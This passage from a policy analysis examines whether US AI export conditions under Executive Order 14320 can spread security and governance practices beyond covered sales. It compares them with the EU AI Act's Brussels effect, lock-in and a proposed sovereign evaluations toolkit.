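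Chip scarcity hardly limits a buyer that needs only a little computing power, because the buyer can rent it from an American, Chinese or local company. The buyer may lack reliable electricity, trained staff and a model that works in its languages, and it will probably favour whoever helps with those. American officials would influence its choice more by paying for some of that help than by threatening to withhold a model.

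## Can export conditions change AI beyond the sales they cover?

Executive Order 14320 aims to spread American standards and governance models around the world. Most AI systems outside the United States will never need an American export licence or a place on the Commerce Department's menu, so export conditions can serve this aim only if they also influence systems they do not cover. The argument that they can has five premises:

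1. Buyers accept the conditions.
2. The conditions require better practice than buyers would adopt anyway.
3. Someone can check whether buyers comply.
4. Buyers who refuse do not end up with something worse.
5. Good practice spreads to systems outside the deal.

Even if nothing spreads, the conditions may make American exports more secure, which could be reason enough to have them.

Whether buyers accept the conditions depends mainly on what they want. A government that wants 300,000 advanced chips has almost no other supplier, while a developer who would accept an open-weight model can download one and ignore the conditions. Compliance is also easier to check for chips because inspectors can count them, but finding out who rents the chips and for what is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify end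 use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but provide no means of doing any of these.

### What would buyers do without the conditions?

A condition changes little at a company that already meets it. IFP recommended that Commerce base its minimum security terms on an existing BIS programme for trusted data centres. The programme's requirements include customer verification, records of use and compliance reports, and IFP described them as "straightforward measures that responsible firms already implement". IFP meant this as reassurance about the cost, but it also implies that the terms would hardly affect a well-run data centre, so most of the benefit would have to come from changing what careless or dishonest operators do.

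For riskier destinations, IFP suggested terms that few companies would adopt on their own, such as location checks on chips and the Defense Department's building standards. It also wanted BIS to have the right to inspect sites and records, which a commercial operator has no obvious reason to offer a foreign government unprompted.

A condition can also make an existing practice last. If a licence requires logs, a data centre is less likely to stop keeping them when its budget shrinks or its security manager leaves. Comparing practices on the day of the sale would miss this benefit.

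Organisations seem to have more room to improve in how they supervise AI than in how they secure it. A report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, summarised by Thomson Reuters, found that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one in ten assess the effects on ethics or human rights. Using the foundation's data, Hajdari (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 12.4% of companies require a person to review individual AI decisions. Some of these companies probably use AI for little more than drafting emails, and others may do more than they disclose. Even so, a requirement to assess a system before using it on patients or job applicants would be new to many buyers.

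The American conditions contain no such requirement and focus on security. The rules most likely to change buyers' behaviour are those on diversion and barred customers, which an operator can profit from breaking.

IFP proposed measuring the programme's influence partly by how many foreign partner organisations adopt American or international standards, using surveys or public references to those standards. The count would need a baseline, because if a Brazilian bank followed NIST's framework before it bought anything, its adoption should not count towards the programme's influence.

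### What do refusing buyers choose?

A company that refuses inspections and then can't get enough chips may not build its data centre. The country would lose the service, but there would be no chips at the site to smuggle out. This outcome is fairly likely for large projects, since Huawei has few chips to spare.

Smaller customers have more options. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and open models such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and a hospital might need only one. IFP found one such machine, from Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek, advertised for sale in nearly 70 foreign countries, though it is unclear whether the companies have sold any abroad. Each machine holds 16 chips, so selling one in each of 70 countries would take 1,120 chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a Gulf data centre.

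Whether the hospital would be worse off depends on the danger. A machine on its own premises could keep patients' records out of any foreign cloud, but the hospital would have to install its own security updates, and no supplier would be watching for misuse. CNAS warns that Chinese AI abroad would give Beijing new opportunities for espionage, influence and coercion. That worry applies more to a service running in a Chinese cloud than to a machine with no outside connection. Losing the sale does not in itself make the buyer less secure, though American officials may regard either purchase as a defeat.

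Refusal is more worrying when the alternative is a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This is plausible for a customer who would otherwise have used a monitored American model, but it does not apply to one who would have downloaded a Chinese model anyway because it was cheaper.

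Buyers also cannot count on China to keep supplying alternatives. Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a shift away from its support for open-weight models, according to an introduction to an article on open weights that appears on the page of CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023). Buyers could keep using copies they had already downloaded but might not be able to get later versions.

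### How much of the market would change?

Suppose American conditions cover 40% of a market, 70% of the buyers they cover accept them, and 80% of those buyers comply. The share of the market that meets the conditions is

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 22.4%

These invented percentages illustrate how quickly the effect shrinks. In a market of 100 equally important systems, 60 are not covered by the conditions, 12 belong to buyers who refuse them, and between 5 and 6 belong to buyers who accept them but break them.

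The 22.4 systems all count as improvements only if none of them would have met the conditions anyway. The 12 refusals reduce the benefit if those buyers choose something less secure than they would have bought without the conditions. The table assumes that each system that gets worse does as much harm as each improved system does good.

| Assumption | Systems improved | Systems made worse | Net change |
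|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing buyers choose equally secure systems | 22.4 | 0 | +22.4 |
| Half of them choose less secure systems | 22.4 | 6 | +16.4 |
| All of them choose less secure systems | 22.4 | 12 | +10.4 |
| As above, and 60% of complying buyers would have met the conditions anyway | 9.0 | 12 | −3.0 |
| As above, and a tenth of the 60 uncovered systems improve by imitation | 15.0 | 12 | +3.0 |

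If the conditions caused all 22.4 improvements, each of the 12 less secure systems would have to do almost twice as much harm as each improved system does good for the conditions to do net harm. If most complying buyers would have behaved well anyway, the threshold is far lower. The result is as sensitive to how many complying buyers needed the conditions as it is to how many buyers refuse them, although critics of strict conditions usually concentrate on the refusals.

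Stricter terms can also lead fewer buyers to accept. If only 50% of covered buyers accept, 16 systems improve and 20 belong to buyers who refuse. If all the buyers who refuse choose less secure systems instead, four more systems become less secure than improve.

A count of systems is a crude measure, because a data centre with 100,000 chips matters more than a hospital's single machine. Weighting by computing power would make the conditions look better, since American suppliers dominate the largest sites. But an average overstates the protection against theft of model weights, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy.

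The spread of safety and security practices beyond the covered sales matters because uncovered sales make up the largest part of the market. A modest improvement there can outweigh many failures among the covered sales.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known way for rules to spread is the Brussels effect, which the law professor Anu Bradford explained in *Exporting Standards* (2014). The European Union sets strict rules for products sold in Europe. Foreign companies adapt their products to keep European customers, and often sell the same version everywhere because it is cheaper. A customer in Peru may get a product that meets European rules that Peru itself doesn't have. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. A de jure effect follows if other governments adopt the rules as law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs.

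Bradford lists five preconditions. American export conditions meet some of them for chips and few of them for models.

| Precondition | EU product rules | US export conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A large market that companies can't ignore | Yes, Europe's consumers | Not directly, as the leverage comes from American supply |
| The capacity to write and enforce rules | Considerable | BIS has legal powers but few inspectors |
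| Strict rules | Often the strictest in the world | Fairly strict on chips, no safety standard for models |
| Targets that can't easily escape | Consumers stay where they are | Chip buyers have few alternatives, model buyers have many |
| High costs of keeping separate standards | Depends on the product | Usually low, as data centres and customer accounts are separate |

A company obeys European rules because it wants European customers, and the rules then affect how it designs its product. An export condition instead applies to a particular sale. If it makes a Malaysian operator check who rents its Nvidia chips, it does not legally require the operator to check who rents its Huawei servers. The operator may do so anyway if running two systems of customer checks costs more than running one.

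Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that separate versions of a product become expensive when a company has to change something basic early in development. This "early forking" means maintaining two products from that point on. A safety requirement that changes how a developer trains its model could therefore spread to every customer. Fences, log-retention periods and customer checks are much easier to vary by site. The American conditions are mostly of this second type, so they are unlikely to have a de facto effect.

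How far safeguards spread beyond a sale also depends on the type of customer. Siegmann and Anderljung expected requirements to spread more for medical devices, which companies sell in many countries, than for government applications, which tend to be regional. Governments are among the main customers that American diplomats approach with export packages. A benefits system built for one ministry may have no global version for its safeguards to spread to.

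In 2022 the two researchers thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about legislation, as the country still has no general federal AI law. Bradford told Revue Européenne du Droit that a country becomes a regulatory power by choice, not simply by having a large market. Congress could therefore create the rules and agencies needed for such an effect, but it has so far shown little sign of wanting to.

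### How companies responded to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the best available test of whether AI rules spread, because it is broad and applies to foreign companies whose systems people use in Europe. So far, it has had a modest effect outside Europe.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's report treats this as evidence that the Act is shaping practice well beyond Europe. The underlying numbers are small. Of 2,973 companies, 13% have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those refer to the Act:

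2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

The 96 companies are about 3% of the sample. Euronews says they have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the same article explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be preparing to follow a law that applies to them. Citing the Act does not show that a company changed its products in Brazil or Japan. The foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

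The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant to American developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was on the wrong path, according to Kroet (2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

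The companies had a practical reason to sign the EU code of practice, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The code may still help customers elsewhere, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU can sell the same model in Nairobi. But Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving models to US government testers since 2024, a year before the code appeared, so it is hard to tell how much testing the code added.

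Companies can also treat markets separately. The Brussels Times article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to earlier European digital rules by redesigning only their EU services or making special European versions. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists tools that make this possible for AI. Anthropic lets customers choose US-only or global processing, Google lets them store prompt logs in a chosen region, and OpenAI keeps a list of supported countries. The separation is incomplete, because some Google services were available only globally.

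A developer can also sell the same model everywhere but release it later in markets with stricter rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% were released late in the EU or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. Most of the regulatory delays came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Most models reached Europe on time, which suggests that the market is too valuable to abandon. The study does not show whether European rules made those models safer for people outside Europe.

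The AI Act has barely been tested. The Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose large fines only on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). Experts quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* called the changes a "partial retreat". Companies have less reason to rebuild their global products around a rule they expect to soften, and this also applies to American conditions that loosen whenever relations with a buyer improve.

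### Laws that copy the conditions

Foreign governments have also been slow to copy the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who blames the Act's complexity, since it combines product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. Other scholars in the article say the EU moved ahead of international efforts at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives Chile as an example of a country following the European approach. It also notes that much of the GDPR's worldwide influence came from governments copying it into their own laws.

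American export conditions are even harder to copy. The security terms for Humain, G42 and QAI are mostly secret, so a parliament in Chile or Kenya can't adopt most of them. The published parts, such as an exemption for companies with American headquarters, often make little sense outside the United States.

A stronger approach would require the buyer's government to change its own law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would use access to advanced chips as an incentive for states to join a shared regime for frontier AI. Such laws could cover every large AI developer in the country, including those that bought no American chips under the deal. The paper acknowledges that large importers without such regulation, such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on their access. They would have reason to, particularly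 if Washington demanded safety laws that it had not passed at home.

### Lock-in, imitation and international standards

Technical lock-in keeps customers with a supplier because moving their data, software and staff elsewhere is expensive. It spreads good practice only if the supplier builds the practice into its product. According to IFP, American companies operated more than a quarter of the AI data centres built outside the United States as of 2025. If they made customer checks and long-term logs standard at every site, these would also apply to customers outside the Exports programme. A buyer that owns its servers could still switch the logs off, even if it depended just as much on American chips.

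Evidence of lock-in in AI is mixed. IFP argues that cloud customers tend to stay because they pay for several connected services, and suggests that officials test this by tracking contract lengths and renewals. But developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code. Lock-in is therefore more likely to preserve practices built into cloud services than safeguards specific to one model.

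Competitors may also imitate a practice if customers come to expect it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks better than DeepSeek's earlier models had. Z.ai may have improved its model to compete with American ones, or the improvement may reflect ordinary technical progress. American export conditions probably did not cause it, because they do not require resistance to hijacking.

International standards offer a better chance of spreading a safety practice. IFP proposed that export packages include a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", software and hardware that a foreign government could use to test AI models itself. The tests would cover jailbreaks, robustness, compliance with local law, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Confidential computing, which protects data while a machine processes it, would let officials test a closed American model on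 site without seeing its weights.

A ministry could use the same tests on a Chinese or domestic model, so testing would extend to systems that no American company had sold. The toolkit would follow methods from NIST and CAISI. Governments that shared results would have a reason to agree on common tests, and they might trust the results more if they had helped write those tests. The April 2026 call requires nothing like this, so the proposal is only an example of what conditions could do.

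### Do wide sales increase American influence?

Supporters of wide sales think that countries will adopt American norms along with American technology. CNAS argues that governments are making basic technological choices now, and that the United States has limited time to make its infrastructure and standards the foundation of their AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the incentive to export products and governance standards as quickly as possible, or, in Oracle's phrase, to "flood the zone". On this view, an American company with a large market share can influence local engineers, regulators and technical committees in ways that an absent one cannot.

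The best reply is that a large market share gives a country influence only if the country has a norm to promote and a credible way to promote it. American officials can offer customer checks, but they have no agreed safety standard for models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* adds that the US will keep its leverage only while its technology is clearly better and allies find the terms of depending on it tolerable. Using the leverage can also weaken it. IFP warns that countries may buy American products but keep them out of critical operations if they fear that Washington will use the products as a weapon.

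Others oppose wide sales because such sales spread dangerous capabilities and make them harder to control later. The US government loses leverage over buyers as the chips arrive, so if it allows sales first and sets conditions later, it could be unable to respond to a new danger.

Supporters can answer that refusing to sell also weakens control. CNAS argued in 2023 that broad bans on chip sales to China could damage American companies' market position, which a future system of AI governance might depend on. That argument is somewhat weaker now, because Chinese companies still make too few chips to replace American ones abroad, but it remains a good reason to keep bans narrow.

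Much of this disagreement is about the form of the sale, since an American-run cloud service can reach many customers without the loss of control that comes with a hardware sale. Chicago Policy Review predicts that the United States will sell systems below the frontier widely and restrict its best ones to selected partners, as it has done with some weapons. That would reduce the danger of wide sales, although a model restricted today may have an open-weight equivalent within months.

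The third view is that the conditions mainly serve American commercial dominance. IFP reports that commentators already speak of "America's AI colonialism". The ownership tests, the investment pledges and the exemption for US-headquartered companies support this view.

Critics make a similar complaint about Europe. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) calls the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" for many countries in the Global South, arguing that it raises costs and holds back local companies. Bradford rejects that charge, arguing that the EU's rules serve its own internal market and their influence abroad is largely a by-product. The US government can't use this defence, because spreading American standards is a stated aim of the executive order. It also weakened its position in 2025 when, according to Bertuzzi, it accused the European Commission of forcing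 American companies to sign the EU's code.

The US government's better defence of its export conditions is that they can be useful whatever the motive behind them. A customer check can stop a smuggler even if the official who wrote it also wanted to help Nvidia. Foreign governments would find this easier to believe if the Commerce Department published the terms and treated every company that met them the same way. As a first step, CNAS has suggested letting companies from selected allies join the Exports programme if they accept its security safeguards and their governments offer American companies similar access.
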